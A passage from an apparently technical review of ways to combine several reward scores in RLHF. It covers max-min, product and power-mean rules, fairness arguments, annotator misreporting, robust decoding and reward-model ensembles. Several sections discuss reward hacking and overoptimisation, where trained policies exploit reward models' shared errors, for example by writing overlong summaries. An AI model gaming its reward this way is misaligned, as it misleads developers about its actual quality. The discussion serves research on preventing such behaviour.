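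Peng and colleagues later found an algorithm that, for smooth rules and a fixed number of scores, is guaranteed to get as close as desired to the best expected welfare. It includes the time and the rewards earned so far in the state, and rounds those rewards to keep the number of states manageable. It runs in pseudopolynomial time, meaning that the running time is polynomial in the numerical size of the inputs. This is consistent with the hardness proof, because there the number of people can grow.

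*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that most published algorithms optimise either the policy-level criterion or a weighted sum, so the response-level criterion is understudied.

### Portfolios that cover a range of power means

After choosing a level, a developer still has to choose the parameter p of the power mean. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, 2025) compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio, so that a decision-maker can compare their outcomes before choosing p. For every p from minus infinity to 1, the portfolio must contain a policy that achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare.

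The algorithm starts at p₀ = −log(N)/log(1/α), where N is the number of scores. The bound given earlier implies that the power mean at p₀ is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the best policy at p₀ is also good enough for every lower p, including max-min. With four scores and α = 0.9, p₀ is about −13. The algorithm then searches for a higher p up to which this policy is still good enough, trains a new policy at that p, and repeats until p reaches 1.

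The search works because the power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's welfare at p = a is at least α times the best possible welfare at a higher value, p = b, then the policy's welfare at every p between a and b is also at least α times the best possible for that p. The power mean still never falls as p rises when it is averaged over answers, so the same algorithm works at both the response level and the policy level.

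The number of policies grows at most in proportion to log(κ)/log(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This guarantee requires all rewards to be positive and weakens as the smallest reward approaches 0, so the choice of baseline matters here as well.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues tested portfolios on three problems, choosing from policies they had already trained. The figures show the fraction of the best welfare that each portfolio achieved at its worst value of p.

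| Problem | Level | Small portfolio | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster | Policy | 0.904 with 2 policies | 1.000 with 5 |
| Calls to participants in a maternal health programme in India | Policy | 0.982 with 2 policies | 1.000 with 7 |
| Taxi with four routes | Response | 0.61 with 2 policies | 0.99 with 10 |

The full search can take a lot of computation. To build the largest portfolio for the health programme, it had to solve 69 times for the best policy at a given p. A version that uses less computation repeatedly tries the middle of the interval that looks worst covered. It needed only seven such steps and achieved 0.990.

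The taxi results were less regular. A portfolio of eight policies achieved 0.87, which missed the target of 0.9, while a portfolio of three achieved 0.97. This is probably because the training algorithm does not reliably find the best policy for each p. No problem was tested at both levels, so the experiments do not show whether the response-level criterion generally needs larger portfolios.

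## The fairness case for max-min and its critics

When each score measures how well a policy serves one group of people, a high average can hide a group that the policy serves badly. Suppose one language model policy scores 0.90 for nine groups and 0.10 for a tenth, for an average of 0.82, while another scores 0.80 for all ten. The equal-weight sum ranks the first policy higher, while the product and max-min rank the second higher. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that a developer who optimises an unweighted average has already made a judgement about how to distribute value.

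In the earlier example from Zhong and colleagues, three alternatives score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) for two parties. All three have the same sum, but the compromise, (0.5, 0.5), has the highest product and the highest minimum. Zhong and colleagues warn that breaking the tie in the sum arbitrarily may leave one party with nothing. If the compromise scored 0.45 for each party, it would have the lowest sum but still the highest product and minimum.

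There is some evidence that averages hide badly served people in practice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a separate preference model to each of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers, and calculated how each would fare under different rules. They measured welfare relative to choosing between two answers at random, and found that some annotators fared worse than this baseline even under the policy with the highest total welfare. The same was true of ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons.

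### Rawls and the worst-off

The max-min rule gets its other name from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they will occupy. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) summarises his argument as saying that someone who does not know which share they will receive will rationally prefer the allocation whose worst share is better.

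Rawls's principle is narrower than max-min over reward scores. It permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, and it ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He measured advantage by primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims. A reward score instead measures how much a group likes an answer. Rawls avoided measures of satisfaction partly because they would give people with expensive tastes a claim to a larger share. In 1974 he added that the principle was meant for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale choices such as how a doctor should treat patients.

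Max-min over reward scores therefore needs its own defence, and one defence appeals to the complaints that groups could make. Let c be the highest minimum that any policy achieves. If a developer chooses a policy whose lowest-scoring group gets less than c, that group can complain that another policy would have left no group as badly off as it is. No group can make this complaint about the max-min policy.

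### A tiny gain at a high price

John Harsanyi criticised Rawls's argument in 1975. He described a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which would require a flight that might crash and kill them. Someone who always avoids the worst possible outcome would have to stay, however small the risk. Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility.

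Suppose nine groups score 0.90 and the tenth scores 0.30 under policy P, while the nine score 0.35 and the tenth scores 0.31 under policy Q. Max-min chooses Q, even though the worst-off group gains only 0.01 and the others lose 0.55 each.

The usual reply is to adopt a less extreme rule. The geometric mean is 0.81 for P and 0.35 for Q, and a soft minimum with α = −10 gives 0.53 and 0.35, so both rules choose P. In the soft minimum, α sets how much others may have to lose to help the worst off, and in this example the choice switches to Q at an α of about −60.

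Behind the veil, the power mean with parameter p is the certain score that a person with constant relative risk aversion of 1 − p would value as much as an equal chance of belonging to any of the groups. The average corresponds to no risk aversion, the product to a risk aversion of 1, and max-min to the limit of infinite risk aversion. Only people with a risk aversion above about 20 would choose Q.

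Harsanyi would have rejected this use of risk aversion, because his utilities come from people's choices between gambles and already reflect their attitude to risk. Reward scores come from comparisons between definite answers, so they don't reflect attitudes to risk. A developer can therefore apply a curve to the scores without counting risk aversion twice, though the comparisons don't show which curve is right.

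Softer rules also give the worst-off group less protection. With ten groups, the product ranks a policy higher if it halves the worst-off group's score but raises each of the other nine by 10%, because 1.1⁹ × 0.5 is about 1.18. With more groups, even smaller gains in each of the others can outweigh such a loss.

Another reply is to guarantee every group a minimum level and maximise the sum above it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best policy under such floors still maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. In their calculations, average welfare fell as the floor rose, and most of the loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. In the example above, a floor of 0.30 allows P, while a floor of 0.31 requires Q. Setting the floor at the highest achievable minimum therefore reduces the sum as much as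 max-min does.

### Harsanyi's theorem for the weighted sum

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1955, does not use the veil of ignorance. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which applies it to RLHF, states its conditions. Each person's preferences between lotteries must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Society's preferences must satisfy the same axioms and treat everyone symmetrically, and if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. Under these conditions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Without the symmetry condition, the result is a weighted sum.

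Which condition max-min breaks depends on where the developer takes the minimum. With Zhong and colleagues' alternatives, policy-level max-min scores both extremes 0 but a coin toss between them 0.5. This violates expected utility, under which a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. Response-level max-min avoids this because both outcomes of the toss have a minimum of 0, so the toss also scores 0. But it ranks the compromise above the toss even though each party expects 0.5 from either, which breaks the indifference condition. The product rule behaves the same way.

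Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society may have good reason to prefer the toss, because it gives both people a fair chance. If he is right, expected utility is the wrong standard for society's preferences, and the theorem does not rule out policy-level max-min. The response-level rule needs a different defence, which is that people should not have to risk a useless answer even if they would accept that risk.

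The theorem also requires a kind of utility that reward models do not supply. *The Sign Estimator* acknowledges that its utilities are defined over definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's are defined over lotteries. The theorem does not provide a way to put two people's utilities into the same units, which a developer needs before giving them equal weights.

### Axioms for the product

John Nash argued for maximising the product from four conditions on a bargaining solution. It should be Pareto-optimal, and it should treat the parties alike when their situations are symmetric. It should not change when the units or zero point of anyone's utility change, provided the baseline is converted in the same way. It should also stay the same when options that were not chosen are removed.

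The proof rescales the gains as in an earlier section, so that the policy with the highest product gives each of the n parties a gain of 1 and no achievable policy has a total gain above n. The larger set of all lists of non-negative gains that total at most n is symmetric, so the first two conditions select a gain of 1 for everyone. Restricting this set to gains from achievable policies removes only rejected options, so the choice stays the same. Undoing the rescaling then gives the policy with the highest product.

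In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used the product to rank all social states. They replaced Nash's baseline, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, with a state that is among the worst imaginable for everybody. In RLHF, Nash's baseline might be the reference policy and theirs a useless or abusive answer. Maximising the product can produce different policies depending on which baseline is used.

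Mandal and Gan adapt the 1979 axioms to reinforcement learning, where each agent's value is its expected total reward under a policy:

- A policy that is better for one agent and worse for none must rank higher (Pareto optimality).
- Exchanging the agents' reward functions must make no difference (anonymity).
- If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must rank equal to it (continuity).
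- The ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio between each agent's values under them (independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality).

They prove that if every state has at least four actions, only the product and increasing transformations of it meet all four axioms. Max-min fails the first because it ranks actions worth (1, 1) and (1, 2) equally, although the second is better for one agent and no worse for the other. It also fails the last, as the earlier example with value vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375) shows. Generalised Gini welfare sorts the values and gives lower ones more weight. With weights of 2/3 on the lower value and 1/3 on the higher, the value vector (0.70, 0.50) has a welfare of 0.57. This measure fails only the last axiom.

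The last axiom therefore decides between the product and the Gini rule, and it rules out comparisons of absolute levels. The axiom is reasonable if each score has its own unknown unit. But a developer who can justify saying that 0.3 for one group is worse than 0.5 for another has no reason to accept it, and without it the theorem does not favour the product.

Mandal and Gan also find the product harder to learn when the environment is unknown. For tasks with H steps and n agents, their bound on the total shortfall during learning grows as nHⁿ⁺¹ for the product but as H² for the minimum. Part of this gap arises because the plain product can itself be as large as Hⁿ. For a language model that gives a single answer, H is 1 and the exponential factor disappears.

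### Gains above the minimum

Because max-min violates the Pareto axiom, it can produce many ties. *Pessimistic Evaluation* reports that 83% of the systems submitted to a 2021 search competition tied when judged by their worst result. The standard remedy is leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest scores. The paper credits leximin to Amartya Sen.

*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines the leximin order for lists of expected utilities, so it applies to a policy's value vector. Leximin ranks (1, 2) above (1, 1) and meets the Pareto and anonymity axioms, but no single number can represent the ranking. It prefers (0.20, 0.90) to (0.20, 0.50), but if the 0.20 in the first vector falls to 0.1999, the preference reverses. An error of 0.0001 in one learned score can therefore override a difference of 0.40 in another.

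Wojtowicz and colleagues instead break ties by choosing the policy with the highest weighted sum among those that give every group at least the highest achievable minimum. If two policies give three groups the values (0.20, 0.30, 0.90) and (0.20, 0.50, 0.50), this method with equal weights chooses the first and leximin chooses the second. Both results are Pareto-optimal, but only leximin continues to prioritise worse-off groups beyond the lowest one.

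With a KL penalty, policy-level max-min has a unique best policy, so leximin makes no difference. The Pareto failure also disappears if the penalty counts as part of each group's value, because a policy that was better for one group and worse for none would have to tie with the best one, and there are no ties. Groups above the minimum still have no weight in training. A developer who wants to count their gains has to use a soft minimum or add a small share of the average to the objective.

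Neither tie-breaking method answers Harsanyi's objection. Leximin still prefers Q to P, because the lowest scores already differ by 0.01.

### A group that no policy can please

If one group scores low whatever the model does, max-min can end up optimising for that group alone. The right correction depends on why the group's scores are low.

Suppose the reference policy scores 0.40 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, policy X scores (0.80, 0.30) and policy Y scores (0.50, 0.35). Max-min chooses Y because the second group has the lower score under both policies, and Y gives it more. The gains over the reference are (0.40, 0.25) for X and (0.10, 0.30) for Y, so max-min on gains chooses X. The second group starts from a low score, but the model can raise that score about as much as the first group's.

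Subtracting a baseline doesn't help if the group's scores hardly vary. Suppose the scores are (0.20, 0.05) for the reference, (0.80, 0.08) for X and (0.30, 0.10) for Y. The gains are (0.60, 0.03) for X and (0.10, 0.05) for Y, so max-min on gains still chooses Y. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 to divide each party's gain by the largest gain it could get. If X and Y are the only alternatives to the reference, this gives (1, 0.60) for X and (0.17, 1) for Y, so max-min chooses X. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses this approach for prediction models and breaks ties by leximin. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a related floor, which lets nobody lose more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained.

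Dividing by the attainable gain makes a gain of 0.05 for the second group count as much as a gain of 0.60 for the first. This is appropriate if the second group's annotators use a narrower range of the rating scale, but it overstates the group's claim if its members care little about which answer they get. If every answer serves the group badly because the model writes poorly in the group's language, no aggregation rule will fix the problem, and the developer has to improve the model's answers in that language first.

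In the extreme case, one group scores 0.10 under every policy and all other groups score higher. Max-min then ranks all policies equally, while leximin compares them by the next-lowest group's score. If the product uses raw scores, the group doesn't affect the ranking, because it contributes the same factor of 0.10 to every policy's product. If the product uses gains over the reference policy, the group's gain is always 0, so every product is 0 and all policies tie.

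### Counting a group twice

Every power mean gives each entry equal weight, so the result can depend on how many entries a group has. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) describes egalitarian welfare as depending on a single voter's utility, and copying that voter doesn't change the minimum.

Take the two parties who want opposite answers, with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the policy randomise. If the first party's average score is x, the second's is 1 − x. Now enter the first party k times. For any p below 1, the power mean is highest when

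x / (1 − x) = k^(1/(1 − p)).

The table gives the first party's average score.

| Rule | Entered once | Entered twice | Entered nine times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | any value | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If each score represents the same number of people, maximising the sum gives the majority everything, while maximising the product divides the answers between the groups in proportion to their size. Max-min fully protects the smaller group, which also means it gives nine people the same claim as nine million. Sen made a similar criticism of leximin, under which the interests of the one worst-off person can outweigh those of any number of others.

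Splitting a group into two identical halves has the same effect as copying it. Splitting it into unlike halves can affect max-min too. Suppose one group averages 0.5 and another 0.4, so the second is the worst off. If half of the first group scores 0.8 and the other half 0.2, separating the halves makes the 0.2 half the worst off. Dividing groups further can lower the minimum but never raise it, and with one person per group, max-min maximises the reward of the least satisfied person.

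Someone has to decide how to divide people into groups before any of the rules can be called fair. Zhong and colleagues take as given who the parties are, how much weight each has, and which of their preferences should count. The question of which preferences should count matters most under max-min, because if a small group wants the model to insult another group, the rule counts its dissatisfaction as much as any other complaint.

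### How groups could gain by misreporting

Developers learn the scores from the feedback of people who may care about the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback, but Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and show that annotators can benefit from lying under both the sum and max-min.

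In their example for the sum, answer a scores (0.50, 0.50) for two labelers and answer b scores (0.75, 0). If both labelers report honestly, answer a wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler claims that answer a is worth 0, a's total falls to 0.50 and b wins, which raises that labeler's true score from 0.50 to 0.75. In the example for max-min, answer b scores (0.75, 0.375) instead. If both labelers report honestly, answer a wins again, with a minimum of 0.50 against 0.375. The same lie reduces a's minimum to 0, so b wins.

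The trick also works against the product. If a scores (0.50, 0.50) and b scores (0.60, 0.375), the products are 0.250 and 0.225, so a wins. If the first labeler reports 0.40 for a instead of 0.50, a's product drops to 0.200 and b wins.

The rules differ in how they respond to exaggeration. Return to the answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1).

- Under the sum, the first group gains by doubling its reported scores, because the policy then always gives its preferred answer.
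- Under max-min, it gains by halving them. The policy equalises the reported averages by giving the group's preferred answer two thirds of the time instead of half.
- Under the product, neither change has any effect. The group can gain by claiming that the other answer leaves it below the baseline. If it reports −0.2 for that answer, it gets its own 58% of the time.

Annotators who only compare answers cannot report numbers, but they can change the scale of the learned score by choosing more or less consistently. A group would try to answer each comparison the same way every time under the weighted sum, but would make some choices at random under max-min.

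Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single dishonest labeler reduces total welfare from close to its maximum to almost nothing. Almost everyone values one answer highly. A second answer is nearly worthless to all, but it has a large amount of some feature that nobody cares about. One labeler, who gains very slightly from the second answer, claims to care intensely about that feature, which gives the second answer the highest sum.

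Preventing such lies can lower total welfare. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best total welfare. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which almost all strategyproof methods are dictatorships when voters have three or more options. A dictator picks an answer worth 1 to them and nothing to the rest, even if another is worth almost 1 to all k labelers, so total welfare is 1 when it could be almost k.

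They escape this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust the average of each feature of its answers independently of the others. For each feature, their method takes the median of the labelers' weights, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. A labeler whose weight is already above the median can't move the median by overstating that weight. Labelers can gain less by lying as each makes more comparisons, and the welfare loss shrinks if the number of labelers grows too. The independence assumption is hard to satisfy for text, where detail and length tend to rise together. The median also offers minorities little protection, because if more than half of the labelers want more of a feature, the policy supplies it, however much the others dislike it.

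Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, a method that gives minorities a share of the answers. For each query, the developer draws a person at random and gives the answer that person prefers. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report matters only when the person who made it is drawn, and then it produces an answer they like less. If there are two opposed groups and each person is equally likely to be drawn, each group gets its preferred answer in proportion to its size, as it does when the developer maximises the product. A single model can reproduce these shares by randomising its answers.

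Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule of this kind when annotators choose with perfect consistency. This seems to conflict with *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, which cites evidence that pooled RLHF resembles the Borda count, a points system that can reward misreporting. The results probably differ because they model each use of the policy as a choice between two answers. With three or more answers, an annotator can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last.

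Random dictatorship can also reduce total welfare to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, because the person drawn to decide usually belongs to the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language-model answers. In those datasets, the method lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

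## The robustness case for max-min

Developers can also defend max-min as a precaution, without appealing to fairness. They may not know how much weight each score deserves, and the reward models that produce the scores may be wrong. Maximising the lowest score offers some protection in both situations, but for different reasons and under different conditions.

### When the right weights are unknown

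If the weights add up to one, a policy's weighted sum is smallest when all the weight is on its lowest average score. If c is the highest minimum that any policy can achieve, the max-min policy's weighted sum is at least c whatever the right weights turn out to be, and no other policy can guarantee more.

This guarantee is only a lower bound, and the max-min policy may still fall far short of the best policy for the right weights. In the earlier example, where the answers score (1, 0) and (0, 2), max-min guarantees a weighted sum of 2/3, but if only the second score matters, always giving the second answer would achieve 2. To minimise the largest possible shortfall, a developer would give the first answer a third of the time. The value vector is then (1/3, 4/3), and the shortfall is at most 2/3 for any weights, but the guaranteed weighted sum drops to 1/3.

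Max-min also covers weights that a developer may consider absurd, such as giving a minor quality all the weight. A developer who can rule some weights out can take the worst case over only the rest. For answers A, B and C, which score (0.95, 0.30), (0.70, 0.50) and (0.56, 0.55), suppose the first score should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case for all three is a weight of 0.4, which gives A 0.56, B 0.58 and C 0.55, so B has the highest worst-case score. C is best under max-min over all weights, and A is best under fixed equal weights.

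### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply the worst-case weights while a language model is writing, without retraining it. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), builds a response in blocks of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It repeats four steps for each block:

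1. The reference model proposes K candidate blocks.
2. A value function for each score predicts the response's final score if the reference model adds that block and then finishes the response. The developers train these functions beforehand on the scores of complete responses.
3. The method searches for the worst-case weights. These minimise the function D(w) defined earlier, with blocks in place of whole answers and predicted values in place of scores. The search starts from equal weights and changes them gradually.
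4. The best-response policy for those weights follows from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with λ in place of 1/β. RMOD approximates this policy by adding the candidate with the highest weighted value.

The approximation in the last step removes the randomisation that max-min may need. If two candidate blocks have predicted values of (1, 0) and (0, 2) and λ is 10, the worst-case weights are about (0.69, 0.31). The best-response policy picks the first block two thirds of the time, but RMOD always picks it, because its weighted value is 0.69 and the second block's is 0.62. Later blocks can make up for this, because the value functions depend on the text written so far.

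Son and colleagues state that a small λ spreads the weights and a large λ concentrates them on the worst score, and they observe this in experiments with λ between 0.1 and 10. But the exact solution can do the opposite. In the earlier two-answer example, all the weight fell on one score once λ was small enough, which corresponds to a strong KL penalty. The observed pattern probably comes from stopping the search early, since the weights start equal and a small λ makes each change small.

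The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 1,024 test prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two reward models based on GPT-2 supplied the scores. RMOD used blocks of 16 tokens, 16 candidates per block and λ = 0.5. The baselines included the same decoding method with equal weights and two models trained on both scores equally, one with direct preference optimization (DPO) and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. In the table, a response wins if the lower of its two ratings from GPT-4o is higher than the lower rating of the reference model's response.

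| Method | Worst-case reward | Win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Same decoding, equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 1.00 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.32 |

The rewards in the second column come from the same reward models used to train the value functions, so the judge's ratings are the more independent test. With 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is as large as RMOD's lead over equal weights. The fine-tuned model kept most of the benefit with a tenth of the running time.

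In a second experiment, with five scores, decoding with equal weights improved other scores but reduced safety, while RMOD improved safety. In a third, with up to ten values such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD always had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of values grew.

When Son and colleagues removed safety from the five scores, RMOD averaged higher than equal weights on all four remaining scores. If the equal-weight decoder had found the highest sum, RMOD could not have done this at a similar distance from the reference model. Part of RMOD's advantage may therefore come from errors in the value functions or from choosing one block at a time, either of which can keep both decoders from maximising their objectives.

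Son and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which generates 16 complete responses and uses the reward models to pick one. Picking the response with the highest minimum score won only 52.6% of the time under the GPT-4o judge, compared with 57.0% for the highest average and 58.5% for the highest helpfulness score. They attribute the poor result to overoptimisation of the harmlessness reward model, meaning that the method tended to pick responses that this model overrated. A guarantee over all weights does not protect against this, because it assumes the scores are correct.

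### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can guard against such errors with an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine their scores for an answer:

- The mean is the average of the scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, so it penalises disagreement. This λ is unrelated to the one in RMOD.

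The lowest score is a lower bound on an answer's true reward if at least one reward model does not overestimate that answer. This model can differ from answer to answer. If every answer the policy gives meets this condition, the policy's average true reward is at least its average lowest score. The comparison is meaningful only if the models' scores have the same zero point and unit as the true reward.

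If at least one model does not overestimate the reward, the lowest score is a lower bound on the true reward. This is weaker than the claim by Coste and colleagues that overoptimisation will not occur in that case. Suppose one answer has a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 0, while another has a true reward of 2 and a lowest score of 1. Both bounds are correct, but moving from the first answer to the second raises the lowest score and reduces the true reward.

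To measure true reward, they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It also labelled pairs of answers written by a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and they trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on these labels. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The five models in each ensemble shared the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer.

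For best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules all improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped labels. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were flipped. In PPO training, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did reduce performance.

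Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and factually consistent summaries. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But in the Reddit and dialogue tasks, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time.

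Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and varying the models' pretraining worked better than varying only their fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum worked less well than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also had to give the models comparable zero points before taking the minimum, so they added a small penalty to reward-model training that pushes the two scores in each preference pair to sum to zero.

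The ensembles still failed when all the models made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. If every model scores long answers too highly, the lowest score is also too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites related work from 2022, in which researchers found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the actual error. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning all the members from one language model.

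Some of the problem remains even when the models' errors are independent. If each of five models independently overestimates half of all possible answers, all five overestimate about 3% of them, or roughly 390 out of 12,500 sampled answers. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score favours these answers. Adding models makes them rarer, but sampling more answers makes finding one more likely.

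Research since then has mostly examined related methods rather than comparing the mean and the minimum again. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates, after subtracting each estimate's average for the prompt to fix its zero point. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a policy trained on an ensemble's mean quickly finds responses that some members, but not all, score too highly. Taking the minimum should block many of these responses, but the paper also argues that too much caution in earlier offline training makes reward hacking worse at this later stage.

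### One formula for the three ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. In an ensemble, p gives each model's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

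r̃ = min over Q of [E_Q(r) + β · KL(Q ‖ p)].

The solution follows the derivation of the optimal policy at the start, with the sign of the reward reversed. Let Q\* be proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). The bracket then equals

β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The second term does not depend on Q, and the first is zero when Q equals Q\* and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore chooses Q\*, and

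r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This is the soft minimum from the earlier section on mathematics, with α = −1/β, so it approaches the mean when β is large and the lowest score as β approaches 0. Expanding the formula for large β gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures skew. Stopping after the second term gives the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if p is a normal distribution, and an approximation otherwise.

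Now suppose two reward models score an answer 1 and 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1.

| β | Adversary's probability for the score of 1 | Soft minimum | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.99 | 1.07 | −3.00 |

At β = 10, both formulas are close to the mean. At β = 0.1, the soft minimum is close to the lowest score, but the variance penalty pushes the result far below it. The penalised rule would rank this answer below one that both models score 0, even though both models score this answer higher. The table uses the variance formula of Coste and colleagues, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of models. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less, which doubles the variance here and makes the last entry −8.

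Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a direct estimate of the soft minimum is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. A small ensemble can also miss the low scores that a larger one would contain, so the direct estimate tends to be too high. The variance estimate is also imprecise, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

They suggest setting λ from the β of the KL penalty instead of tuning it separately. This assumes the same β for the adversary and the policy, which they do for simplicity and the derivation doesn't require. The suggestion can lead to extreme caution. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in PPO training, which would make λ equal to 50, but the value they found best for best-of-n selection was 0.5.

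Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. If p correctly described what the developer knows about the true reward, choosing the answer with the highest mean would maximise the expected true reward, however many answers the developer searched. Hahami and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to derive an optimistic formula, β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain answers. Caution is justified if large errors are worse than their average effect suggests, or if the developer doesn't trust p on the unusual answers that training finds. Shared errors are a strong reason to distrust p, but the soft minimum cannot correct an error that all the models share, because it never falls below the lowest score in the ensemble.

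### What caution costs

Random noise makes the lowest of several scores too low. If five reward models are correct on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s, their lowest score averages 1.16s below the true reward. With ten models, the gap grows to 1.54s. An equal gap for every answer would not affect the ranking, but models usually disagree more about unfamiliar answers. Suppose a familiar answer has a true reward of 1.0 and an error standard deviation of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has a true reward of 1.5 and an error standard deviation of 0.6. The lowest of five scores averages 0.88 for the familiar answer and 0.80 for the unfamiliar one, so ranking by the minimum tends to put the worse answer first.

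A single badly calibrated model can also determine the minimum for every answer. If one of five models scores every answer 2 points too low and the models otherwise differ by less than that, the minimum always comes from that model. Training then exploits its mistakes, and the other four models have no effect. By contrast, this offset lowers the mean by 0.4 for every answer, so the ranking by mean stays the same.

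Caution can also reduce the average reward. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores several reworded versions of each candidate response and chooses the candidate with the highest soft minimum. Compared with choosing the highest mean, this reduced the average reward score of Llama 3.1 8B's responses from 4.53 to 4.46 on one benchmark and from 4.52 to 4.25 on another. Qwen 2.5 7B's results also fell slightly. In a separate evaluation by several human raters, the average rating rose from 7.56 to 7.84, so a lower reward score doesn't necessarily mean a worse response.

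Zou and colleagues also applied a soft minimum across three different reward models, after putting their scores on a similar scale for each prompt. On 500 prompts, the selected response beat the baseline on 278, tied on 173 and lost on 49. The same three models chose and judged the responses, so this test cannot detect errors the models share.

### Different estimates and different people

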